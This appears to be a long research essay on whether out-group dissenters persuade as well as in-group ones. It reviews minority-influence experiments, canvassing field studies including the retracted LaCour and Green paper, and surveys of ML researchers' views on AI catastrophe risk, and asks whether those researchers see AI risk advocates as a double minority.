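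The difference could reverse the conclusion about compounding. In the invented figures used earlier, the in-group source achieves a shift of 1.0 with the majority view and 0.6 with the minority view, a penalty of 0.4 for dissent, and the out-group dissenter achieves 0.3. Even with these figures fixed, the conclusion depends on the shift that an outsider with the majority view achieves. If that shift is 1.1 because the audience values independent agreement, separate penalties would predict 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 for the out-group dissenter, so 0.3 would show strong compounding. If the audience dislikes the group so much that its support for the majority view causes a shift of −0.2, the same calculation predicts −0.6, and 0.3 would show that dissent had helped the outsider.

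## When out-group dissenters persuade as well as in-group ones

In several experiments, out-group dissenters had as much influence as in-group ones, and in a few they had more. The outcome depended on who would see participants' answers, which opinions the researchers measured and when, how the dissenters argued, and what participants thought of their own group. Some of these results are weaker than later summaries suggest.

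### Answers that nobody else will see

In *Ingroup and outgroup minorities*, Martin (1988) tested 68 British fourteen-year-olds using a text about student grants from either their own school or a rival one. The pupils favoured their own school's text only when other pupils were going to see their answers. When they answered privately, using a ballot box, the source made no difference. They also changed their opinions more in private than in public. Perhaps they objected less to the rival school's arguments than to being seen to accept them.

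The experiment was too small to show that the two schools had equal influence in private. With about 17 pupils in each of the four conditions, Martin had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was around one standard deviation or larger, and could easily have missed a moderate in-group advantage. A significant gap in public and a non-significant one in private also do not prove that privacy reduced the gap, because the two gaps may not differ significantly from each other.

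A second experiment in Martin's (1988) *Minority influence and social categorization* again found that in-group dissenters had more influence in public, while out-group dissenters had at least as much in private. Mugny and Pérez report that out-group dissenters had more influence on private answers across this series, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore suggest that the in-group's advantage disappears in private, not that it reverses.

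Martin (1988), in *Minority influence and 'trivial' social categorization*, divided pupils into groups by a trivial criterion. Even in public, in-group dissenters had detectably more influence than out-group ones only if the pupils also believed that they resembled the other members of their own group.

Clark and Maass's abortion study is the main evidence against the importance of privacy, because in-group minorities changed participants' private opinions and out-group minorities did not persuade anyone. Two differences between this study and Martin's might explain the conflicting results. Clark and Maass's participants saw a majority position beside the minority's, whereas Martin's pupils read only one text. The pupils would also become eligible for the grant in a year or two, so they had a reason to like the proposal whoever made it. Out-group dissenters may win support in a secret ballot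 more easily when they offer listeners money than when they ask them to change their moral views.

### Changes on related questions

Out-group sources have sometimes had more influence than in-group ones on opinions that they did not mention. In 1984 Aebischer, Hewstone and Henderson studied high-school students who preferred hard rock. They told some that 80% of pupils at high schools like their own preferred new wave, and told others the same about pupils at vocational schools, which prepared them for less prestigious careers. According to Mugny and Pérez, the two sources had about the same direct influence on preferences for new wave. But students who heard about the vocational pupils more often chose contemporary music, which neither source had recommended but which resembled new wave in several respects.

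In *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny’s Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, Alvaro and Crano (2017) give a different account, in which the minority preferred hard rock. In each account, the students moved towards contemporary music.

Doise and colleagues' 1986 experiment on coloured patterns had a similar result. Members of people's own sex had more influence on their choice of colours, but members of the opposite sex had more influence on a related preference for patterns with more or fewer elements.

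Neither experiment compares a double minority with a single minority, because the in-group source in each was a majority of the participant's own group. Conversion theory predicts that a majority will have little hidden influence, so the out-group might have had more influence on the related question simply because the in-group source was a majority. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a small group of high-school students who liked new wave.

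An experiment on pollution that Pérez and Mugny published in 1985 used both in-group and out-group minorities. Teenage girls read a text that blamed women for several kinds of pollution. The experimenters attributed it to a woman or a man, and presented it either as that person's opinion or as representative of the author's sex. Representative texts changed the girls' opinions on related questions, although the girls were more resistant to the points those texts argued. Texts presented as one person's opinion had no notable effect on related questions. This was true for both male and female authors, so speaking for a group seems to have mattered more than which group it was.

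### Two weeks later

In April 1981, more than 80% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give foreign workers more rights. A few days before the vote, Mugny, Kaiser and Papastamou asked nearly 400 Swiss participants to read a one-page text in favour of foreigners, written by a minority group of activists. The text began "We Swiss" or "We foreigners", but the wording was otherwise the same. Some versions used humanitarian arguments, such as the need to guarantee basic human rights, while others used sociopolitical arguments about the social rights all workers should have.

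Participants formed a better impression of the Swiss activists than of the foreign ones, and at first moved further towards their position. Two weeks later, the researchers asked the opinion questions again without showing the text. The foreign activists had now gained influence, but only if they had used humanitarian arguments. Participants had seen some truth in what these activists said even while judging them unfavourably, which may explain why the argument influenced them after their first reaction had passed.

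This is weak evidence for a general delayed effect. The experimenters had also asked some participants to explain the text by its writers' personalities, and the foreign activists made no delayed gain in that condition. The gain appeared in one of eight combinations of nationality, type of argument and personality instruction. Testing eight combinations separately at the usual 5% threshold gives about a one in three chance of at least one false positive. The foreign activists also started from a lower point, so a gain does not mean that they overtook the Swiss ones. The vote took place between the two measurements, which may have changed how participants thought about the issue.

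### Conciliatory outsiders and confrontational insiders

A 1984 study by Mugny and colleagues suggests that outsiders need to argue differently from insiders. Several hundred Swiss people and young second-generation immigrants read demands on behalf of foreigners from a minority of either Swiss or foreign activists. Neither group of activists was more influential overall. The foreign activists had more influence when they gave humanitarian reasons, which most people already accepted, and the Swiss activists had more when they gave sociopolitical reasons, which were more divisive. The pattern was strongest among Swiss participants and among people whose opinions were already close to the activists'.

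Mugny and Pérez think that a dissenter's influence rises with the conflict she creates up to a point and then falls, because people can easily ignore too little conflict and stop listening when there is too much. An outsider's identity already creates some conflict, so she reaches that point with a less confrontational argument. Suppose that being an outsider adds 2 points of conflict, a conciliatory argument adds 1, a confrontational argument adds 3, and influence is greatest at 3 points. The outsider then does best with the conciliatory argument (2 + 1) and the insider with the confrontational one (0 + 3), and the two can be equally influential.

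Suspected self-interest could also explain the results. A foreigner who demands social rights for foreign workers seems to want something for himself, while a Swiss activist making the same demand does not. Humanitarian reasons may make the foreigner's motive matter less because they rest on a principle his listeners already hold. The study cannot separate these explanations because the two versions differed in their reasons, not just their tone.

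Pérez and Mugny varied tone more directly in an experiment on Christians. Participants read a pro-foreigner text from a minority that also called itself Christian. The minority relied either on the Bible or on political arguments, which many in these circles disapproved of. It described its demands either as "desirable" or as absolutely indispensable to any Christian worthy of the name. The biblical minority had more influence when it was uncompromising and the political one when it was mild, though this was clear only for humanitarian demands. However, the political minority was at the edge of the participants' group, not plainly outside it.

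Sharon Wolf found a similar pattern in her 1979 study of simulated juries. In each group of four, a confederate argued for much lower damages than the others wanted, and either held firm or eventually expressed some doubt. In close-knit groups, holding firm worked better unless the others could vote to exclude the confederate from the next task, in which case expressing doubt worked better. Mugny and Pérez plausibly treat a dissenter who is safe from exclusion as comparable to an insider, but Wolf did not vary group membership.

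The conflict explanation can fit almost any result, which is its weakness. Researchers can attribute a confrontational outsider's failure to too much conflict and his success to the right amount. A better test would measure the conflict each message creates before measuring its influence, and would include several levels of conflict for both insiders and outsiders. It should also measure more than open agreement. Butera and colleagues note that in Mugny's experiments flexible minorities generally had more open influence than rigid ones, but about the same indirect influence.

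### When the dissenter's own side is unpopular

An in-group dissenter benefits from membership only if the audience values the group. In *The effects of ingroup-outgroup membership on minority influence*, Martin (1992) again divided people by a trivial criterion, but this time told them that earlier research had found the members of one group to be friendly, reliable and intelligent, and the members of the other to be less so. The in-group minority had more influence when the in-group had the good reputation, and the out-group minority had more when the out-group did.

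This result helps with a problem in the gay-rights experiments, which could not separate the effect of being an outsider from that of belonging to a group the audience looked down on. In Martin's experiment, reputation mattered more than membership. But he always praised one group at the other's expense, so participants who followed the out-group may have wanted to distance themselves from an in-group he had just criticized. They also had little reason to defend a group they had belonged to for only a few minutes, whereas members of an established group, such as nurses, would probably dispute research that called their group unreliable before they took advice from outsiders.

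Some listeners mind dissent more when it comes from their own group. Before reading the activists' message, the Swiss participants in the 1981 experiment said what percentage of the population should be foreign. The actual figure was about 16%. Those who wanted at least that percentage were more willing to accept the message from Swiss activists than from foreign ones. Those who wanted between 9% and 12% thought much less of the foreign activists than of the Swiss ones, but reacted less strongly against the message when it came from the foreigners.

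Mugny and Pérez suggest that the hostile participants thought being Swiss meant putting the Swiss first. These participants could expect a foreigner to defend foreigners, but a Swiss activist who did so challenged their idea of their own group. In related research from 1988, Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens found that Belgian students judged dislikeable Belgians more harshly than dislikeable North Africans. An insider's advantage may therefore be smallest among the people who disagree with her most. Still, the foreign activists only provoked less resistance from the hostile participants, which is not the same as persuading them.

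Identity may also matter less when the disagreement is very large. In an experiment from the early 1970s, Lemaine, Lasch and Ricateau asked women students to judge how far a point of light had moved in a dark room. A confederate, whom the experimenter presented as a political ally or opponent, also gave estimates. When her estimates differed moderately from a student's, the student followed an ally more than an opponent. When the estimates differed enormously, the confederate had the most influence, and her politics made no difference. Mugny and Pérez infer that people feel less need to distinguish themselves from someone who is already completely different. Applying this to moral or political disputes would be risky, because an extreme claim there also shows which side someone is on.

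### Mixed teams

In the scenarios and simulated teams of Katherine Phillips's 2003 paper *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence*, out-group dissenters had an advantage over in-group ones. Phillips explains this by whether differences of opinion match differences in group membership. If two nurses and an accountant are choosing a shift pattern, for example, the differences match when the accountant disagrees with both nurses, but not when one nurse sides with the accountant against the other.

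Phillips's account predicts the opposite of the double-minority finding because it treats a match between a dissenter's different identity and different opinion as helpful. On the social identity account, nurses can more easily reject an accountant who disagrees with them because she differs from them in both profession and opinion. On Phillips's account, the nurses expect the accountant to disagree, so they are less upset and can get on with the discussion. Disagreement from a fellow nurse upsets them more because they expected her to agree.

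The comparison also differs from the one in the double-minority experiments. In Phillips's teams, the in-group dissenter faces a majority that includes an outsider. The other nurse agrees with an accountant and disagrees with a fellow nurse, and that alliance may cause some of her discomfort. The conservative men who heard the liberal confederates in 1982 had no outsider on their side, since everyone who shared their view was a man.

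Phillips's results are a better guide to what might happen if an outsider joined a working group than to how a public audience would receive her. Teammates share a task and the consequences of ignoring useful information. They can ask the dissenter what she means, and in a team of three she is a third of the group. Readers of a newspaper article share no task with its author and can stop reading. Some of the results concern feelings or team performance rather than influence, and colleagues can take an expected objection calmly without changing their minds.

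### Whether being an outsider can help

The strongest claim that being in an out-group can be an advantage comes from Pérez and Mugny (1987), in *Paradoxical effects of categorization in minority influence*. They gave 165 Spanish high-school girls a text that argued for legal abortion, an unpopular position in Spain at the time. They attributed the text to a minority of either girls or boys, and told participants that either most girls or most boys opposed its position. Afterwards the girls gave their opinions on abortion, which measured direct influence, and on contraception, which the text did not mention.

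The text had less direct influence when most girls opposed it. Its indirect influence appeared when its authors and their opponents belonged to different groups. This could mean a few boys who supported abortion while most girls opposed it, which is a double minority in the usual sense. It could also mean a few girls whom most boys opposed, although those girls were insiders. The advantage that Pérez and Mugny describe seems to come from the two sides belonging to different groups, and not simply from the minority being outsiders.

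Alvaro and Crano describe the results less favourably for outsiders, reporting that the indirect influence was strongest for the female minority and that the male minority had little influence on opinions about either abortion or contraception. Both accounts can be right about girls opposed by boys, but they conflict over boys opposed by girls, the case that matters most for double minorities. The experiment had only about 41 girls in each condition. The boys also had a less obvious personal stake in abortion than the girls, so any influence they had may be partly due to their apparent lack of self-interest.

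Pérez and Mugny later developed their explanation into conflict elaboration theory, which Souchet, Tafani and colleagues (2006) summarise in *Influence sociale selon le statut numérique et l'appartenance sociale de la source*. Listeners have to decide whose side they are on and whether the argument has any merit. Choosing a side is hard when the dissenter is in-group, because agreeing with her could make a listener a deviant and her dissent threatens the group's unity, so the listener may think about little else. With an out-group dissenter, the listener can quickly decide "she isn't one of us" and then consider the argument. He may also feel guilty about dismissing a minority because of its group, and examine its argument more closely for a better reason to reject it. Either process could change his mind without making him agree openly.

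David and Turner argue that conversion requires a shared identity. On their view, disagreement makes people doubt their own opinion only when it comes from someone they expected to agree with. A nurse who learns that accountants like longer shifts has no reason to reconsider, because she sees accountants as different from her. She might reconsider if she began to think of both of them as hospital staff, but the accountant would then be an insider. Phillips's account also assumes that people expect colleagues to agree with them, but it concludes that unexpected disagreement makes them uncomfortable, whereas David and Turner conclude that it makes them think.

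Their 1999 experiment with an extreme feminist faction supports this view. According to Souchet and colleagues, participants who rejected the message when the setting stressed divisions among feminists still rejected it later if the researchers first reminded them of that setting. This suggests another explanation for the foreign activists' delayed gain in Switzerland, where nobody reminded participants who had written the text. Those participants may have forgotten the "We foreigners" and remembered an appeal to human rights, which they could accept as their own principle. David and Turner's view is hard to test because almost any persuasive outsider shares some wider group with the audience. Researchers have to measure whether listeners see a shared identity before they measure whether the outsider persuades them.

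Souchet and colleagues tested both theories with 91 women and 88 men studying psychology in Aix-en-Provence. The students learned the views on drugs of a majority or a minority, made up of either their own sex or the opposite sex. Pérez and Mugny's conflict elaboration theory predicts that out-group minorities will have hidden influence, while David and Turner's theory predicts that in-group minorities will. Among women, only the male minority had hidden influence, as conflict elaboration theory predicts. Among men, both male and female minorities did. Neither theory explains the whole pattern, which Souchet and colleagues suggest reflects men's dominant position over women.

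The experiment had about 22 students in each of its eight conditions, so the difference between men and women needs replication. It also does not quite provide the four-way comparison that a test of compounding requires, because a majority of men who disagree with a woman student is not the same as a man who shares the opinion of most women. On open agreement, men followed only the male majority. Since the other three sources had no effect, the men's results cannot show whether the penalties for dissent and outsider status compound, because either one alone had already reduced influence to zero.

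Both theories might be partly right if the most effective dissenter is part insider and part outsider. Souchet and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which a minority shared three, two, one or none of three characteristics with participants. Only the minority that shared one had hidden influence. Participants could easily tell themselves apart from it, as Pérez and Mugny's explanation requires, but they had something in common with it, as David and Turner's requires. An accountant who used to be a nurse might be in a similar position on a hospital ward.

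## What field experiments with gay and transgender canvassers found

In most of the experiments described so far, the dissenter was a confederate or the supposed author of a text. Some organisations that campaign door to door and by phone have let researchers compare gay or transgender advocates with others who make a similar case. If Clark and Maass's gay-rights experiments are a good guide, the gay and transgender advocates should be less persuasive.

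### A retracted claim about gay canvassers

The best-known comparison found the opposite, but *Science* retracted it within six months. In December 2014 the political scientists Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center had discussed same-sex marriage with voters in areas that had supported California's ban on it in 2008. A week later, *Pushing at an open door* (2014), on the political science site Good Authority, quoted their main result, that gay and straight canvassers both changed minds at first but only the gay canvassers' effects lasted. On a five-point scale, the reported initial effect was 0.56 points for straight canvassers and 0.41 for gay canvassers. Nine months later, the effects were 0.07 and 0.77. If the study had been reliable, it would have been much stronger evidence for a delayed advantage than the foreign activists' gain in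 Switzerland.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who admired the study, began planning an extension in early 2015. Their pilot survey in May had a notably lower response rate than LaCour and Green had reported. They contacted the survey firm they thought had done the original fieldwork. The firm said it did not know of the project and had never employed the person they asked for.

Broockman and Kalla then went back to the data with help from Peter Aronow. Their report, *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow 2015), listed eight problems, most of them in voters' ratings of gay people on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. People's ratings normally vary a good deal from one survey to the next, but these hardly did. In the second of LaCour's two studies, 231 of the 1,203 voters whom nobody had canvassed chose exactly 50 in the first survey, as people often do, but only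 34 of 1,039 chose it in the next. The first ratings also had the same distribution as those in a national survey from 2012, and the researchers could produce something very like the later ratings by adding random noise to that survey's data. They thought that no single problem was decisive, but that together the problems suggested LaCour had not collected the data as described.

Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May 2015, and the journal retracted it nine days later. According to the retraction notice, LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that the paper misdescribed its funding and the payments to participants. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. PBS reports that he denied the allegations but said he could not prove his case because the original data no longer existed.

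The retraction removes the evidence that gay canvassers do better, but it is not evidence that they do worse. Even if the study had been carried out as described, it would have been a poor test of a double minority. In the data that Broockman and colleagues examined, 48% of voters in the first study favoured same-sex marriage before the canvassing and 43% opposed it, so the canvassers were arguing for the more popular view.

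### Transgender canvassers in Miami

Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment in Miami, on attitudes to transgender people. They invited 68,378 registered voters by post to take an online survey, and 1,825 did. They randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. The 56 canvassers spoke to 501 of these voters.

The main conversation lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether the experience helped them understand what transgender people go through.

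Broockman and Kalla (2016) report in *Durably reducing transphobia* that these conversations raised voters' ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a feeling thermometer, more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. Voters who had discussed transgender people remained more accepting than the recycling group in all four follow-up surveys, the last three months later. The researchers presented the surveys as a general study of public opinion, so voters had little reason to answer to please the canvassers.

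The effect on support for a law against discrimination was less clear. The two groups did not differ in the first two follow-up surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition. In the next survey, the group that had discussed transgender people was 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale.

The Miami study supported the retracted LaCour and Green paper's claim that a short conversation can have lasting effects, but not its claim about the canvasser's identity. LaCour and Green claimed that only gay canvassers had lasting effects, whereas in Miami both transgender and non-transgender canvassers did. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) was therefore only partly right to present the Miami study as a sign that the retracted paper had been correct after all.

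Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned geographic clusters of voters to one of the 15 transgender canvassers or one of the 41 others. But researchers cannot randomise a canvasser's identity, so the transgender canvassers may also have differed from the others in warmth or experience.

The experiment was too small to compare transgender canvassers closely with the others. The overall effect was about four times its standard error. Even if each kind of canvasser had spoken to half the voters, the standard error of the difference between their effects would have been twice the overall one, or about half the size of the overall effect. A difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% threshold, which here is 1.4 times the overall effect. If the average effect was 10 points, one kind of canvasser would need an effect of about 17 points and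 the other about 3. If the transgender canvassers had been only half as persuasive as the others, the experiment would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it.

The contrast in identity was also weaker than it looks. All the canvassers introduced themselves as volunteers from SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organisation, so voters may have seen the others as outsiders too.

It is also doubtful that the canvassers were an opinion minority. Miami-Dade's elected commissioners had passed the law in December 2014, and the canvassers were trying to prevent a backlash against it. The conversations worked both on voters who started out more accepting than average and on those who were less accepting. Some of the more accepting voters shared a transgender canvasser's view, though not their identity.

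### Callers who said they were gay

The political scientists Brian Harrison and Melissa Michelson ran a telephone experiment with One Iowa, a group that campaigned for marriage equality. In a 2015 article for Good Authority, they report that callers who identified themselves as lesbian or gay were less effective at raising donations than callers who were straight or did not come out.

These calls went to One Iowa's supporters, so the callers' view was not a minority one. A gay caller was therefore close to the case that the 1980s experiments left out, an outsider with the popular view. If the result is right, outsider status can make a speaker less effective even when the audience agrees with her. But a supporter who refuses to donate has not changed her mind about marriage, and she may feel that a gay caller is asking for personal help instead of representing a cause.

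The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the caller's identity. Many of One Iowa's volunteers were straight and could not use the script in which the caller came out, and some gay volunteers did not want to, so the callers who used it may have differed from the rest in skill or confidence. That script also had extra lines about pride in being an Iowan and about the state's Supreme Court.

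Harrison and Michelson say that shared identity helped throughout a series of 15 experiments. In Wisconsin, fans of the Green Bay Packers football team read a statement in favour of same-sex marriage. Support was 14 percentage points higher among those who thought it came from LeRoy Butler, a former Packers player, than among those who thought it came from the rapper Jay-Z. Butler's name made no difference to people who weren't fans, so he was not simply more persuasive than Jay-Z in general. Still, fans look up to a team's hero more than to an ordinary member of their group.

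The clearest case of an unpopular view comes from July 2012, when callers asked African Americans in the Atlanta area whether they supported same-sex marriage. About 28% said yes to callers who were not black, compared with more than 41% to black callers, whose script also mentioned President Obama's support. The caller's race and the script changed together, so either could explain the gap. Because people answered aloud to the caller, the experiment measured public influence. Harrison and Michelson measured attitudes only during the contact, and they accept that gay canvassers might still do better in the long run.

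### Black and white speakers, in person and on video

An outsider might do better in person because listeners are anxious to behave well. Norton, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *The Persuasive Appeal of Stigma* (2007) with 44 white women at the University of Virginia. Each listened to a black or white student confederate argue that undergraduates should have to pass comprehensive exams to graduate, then gave her opinion after the confederate had left the room. Black speakers were more persuasive than white ones, whether their arguments were strong or weak. Participants also said they had tried harder to make a good impression on the black speakers, who reported more nodding, smiling and verbal agreement.

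Norton and colleagues think this politeness led to real agreement, because a listener who nods along may come to believe that she agrees. They tested the idea with 76 white Harvard students, some of whom met the speaker while others watched a video. The table shows average attitudes to the exams on a standardised scale, where zero is roughly the average for all participants.

| | Black speaker | White speaker |
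|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| On video | −0.22 | 0.06 |

The difference on video was not statistically significant. Participants tended to like the black speakers more in both settings, but liking and agreement were correlated only in person.

The speakers were probably arguing for a minority view, since few students want another exam, though nobody told the participants what other students thought. A black speaker may also have seemed to be arguing against her own interest, if participants held the stereotype that black students do badly in exams. That would be augmenting, but it should have helped her on video as well.

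Only 31 of the Harvard students met a speaker in person. In a sample that small, a difference has to be about three quarters of a standard deviation to reach significance, so the study probably exaggerates the advantage if the real one is smaller. Each experiment also had only two black speakers, so one unusually likeable speaker could account for much of the difference, although she would have to be less likeable on video.

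Norton and colleagues expect this advantage only for groups that people feel they must not openly disparage. They give black and disabled people as examples, and contrast them with obese people, whom many still feel free to mock. The advantage also depends on listeners staying in the conversation, and white people often avoid or cut short conversations with black people.

### Why the results differ from those of the 1980s

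Meeting an advocate in person cannot be enough to remove the handicap, because participants in the 1982 experiment and the gay-rights discussions also met the out-group advocates, who were still at a disadvantage.

However, those participants sat among members of their own group, who would notice if they gave way. Voters usually talk to a canvasser alone, and Norton and colleagues' participants also met the speaker one to one. Voters in Miami answered questions online days or weeks later. This difference in privacy fits Martin's results on public and private answers, but it does not explain the private resistance in Clark and Maass's abortion study.

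Canvassers also listen, whereas someone reading a text has nobody listening to them, and a confederate with a fixed position may listen badly. In later experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, Kalla and Broockman found that arguments alone had no detectable effect, while conversations that also included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories did. People may find it easier to change their minds when they do not have to admit to a critic that they were wrong. But listening could help insiders as much as outsiders, which would make both more influential without closing the gap between them.

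A transgender canvasser has another advantage when the subject is transgender people. Voters who enjoy the conversation have met a likeable member of the group they are about to rate, which may improve their rating even if her arguments don't persuade them. This benefit could offset a penalty for being an outsider, but it would largely disappear if she were canvassing about taxes.

Norms have also changed. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 46% in 2010. A straight student in the 1980s had less reason to worry about seeming prejudiced against gay people than a white student in 2007 had to worry about seeming racist. Politeness could therefore have helped Norton and colleagues' black speakers without helping the gay advocates of the 1980s. It explains the Miami results less well, because Broockman and Kalla describe prejudice against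 transgender people as still extremely common there and elsewhere in the country.

The field results may not contradict the older ones. Small experiments produce significant results mainly when they overestimate an effect, so the handicap for out-group dissenters may be smaller than the published experiments of the 1980s suggest. The Miami study could easily have missed a moderate handicap. Most of the field studies also tested outsiders whose view was already fairly popular with their audience. The clearest exception was the Georgia calls, where callers who shared their listeners' identity did better.

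## Whether machine learning researchers treat AI risk advocates as a double minority

Like most of the canvassers, AI risk advocates may be outsiders to ML researchers but hold a view that is fairly popular among them. Many of these researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, but far fewer think it probably will, so whether an advocate's view is a minority one depends largely on how likely the advocate says a catastrophe is.

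### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed ML researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the newest results. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the project invited 19,874 people in December 2024 who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers had answered.

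Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These estimates cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Advocates sometimes leave out the second possibility. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has close ties to the rationalists, describes the median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

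The median answer to the same question was 5% in the 2023 survey, so the typical estimate seems to have doubled in about a year, though opinion probably changed less than that. The researchers' mean answer in 2023 was 16.2%, about two points below the 2024 mean, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which compared the 2023 answers with those of AI models. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents raise their estimates. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that a similar question, about the chance that AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", had a median answer of 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

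Researchers also disagree widely, which the averages don't show. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Advocates therefore do not face a united majority like the one experimenters describe to participants in minority influence studies. An advocate who puts the risk at 10% is near the middle of the field, while one who puts it at 80% is at the edge.

Low response rates make all these figures uncertain. One reader of Grace's (2024) summary of the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% had responded, and that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Suppose that only 30% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. If 17% of them answered the 2024 survey and 7% of the others did, the response rate would be 10%, and 51% of respondents would put the risk at 10% or more, the same share AI Impacts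 found. The survey also probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Newer surveys are much smaller. The website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a widely read warning about extinction. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected it to be bad.

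In November the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number. With so few people, the survey illustrates the disagreement better than it measures it.

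### Worth worrying about, but not likely

A researcher can take AI risk seriously and still think it is overstated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these shares add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

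The AI safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship he belonged to, do not explain the high level of concern. They made up only about 9% of respondents, and the academics' average agreement that researchers should be concerned was 3.95 on a five-point scale. The two groups disagreed much more about whether people overstate the risks, with academics averaging 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

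*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of surveyed ML researchers wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the question defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher who had never thought about extinction could easily agree.

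"Catastrophe" is just as broad a term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks in three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

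In the experiments by Martin and by Moscovici and Personnaz, less than a fifth of people supposedly held the minority view. By that standard, the 26% of researchers who see at least a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment are a fairly large minority. Those who think it more likely than not must be a smaller group within that 26%. The table combines these opinions with the two ways researchers might see the speaker.

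| | Researchers see the speaker as one of them | Researchers see the speaker as an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| "Researchers should be concerned about catastrophe" | Insider with a common view | Outsider with a common view |
| "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" | Single minority | Double minority |

However, researchers may not know how common a view is. In the experiments, the experimenter usually told participants, but an ML researcher has to guess from conversations, conference talks and social media. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team behind another survey complaining that the loud voices of a few powerful people drown out a wide range of views among AI researchers. A researcher who hears mostly from people who dismiss the risk could mistake a colleague with an average estimate for an extremist.

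### Signs of a group boundary

There is much less evidence about identity. The surveys cover ML researchers' views on AI but not their views of rationalists or effective altruists, so any evidence of a boundary between the groups is indirect.

Vocabulary may be one sign that an advocate is an outsider. Field asked his respondents how well they knew several concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. In his table, 63% of all respondents and 70% of academics had never heard of it or knew only the name. (He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the table.) An advocate who uses the term without explaining it will therefore confuse many of her listeners and may sound like someone from another field.

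But specialists in every discipline use unfamiliar words. Field found that 43% of respondents knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, yet nobody would call the people who study it outsiders. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with ML concepts than other respondents were. This gap could hurt them more than their jargon, because colleagues may take it as a sign that they do not know how the systems work.

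Field also found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned, and he recommends that advocates begin by explaining the concepts. His recommendation assumes that knowledge causes concern, but people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Researchers with friends in the safety community may also pick up the vocabulary and the worry from them, in which case an explanation from a stranger might have little effect.

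The closest thing to evidence on whether the speaker's identity matters comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022. According to Field's summary, ML researchers preferred material aimed at an ML audience, which tends to be written by ML researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. This fits the idea that in-group sources have an advantage, but the researchers may have been responding to the style, and might like a technical paper by a philosopher just as much.

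The safety community also has its own institutions. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It identifies four ways their ideas develop and spread: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and so lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

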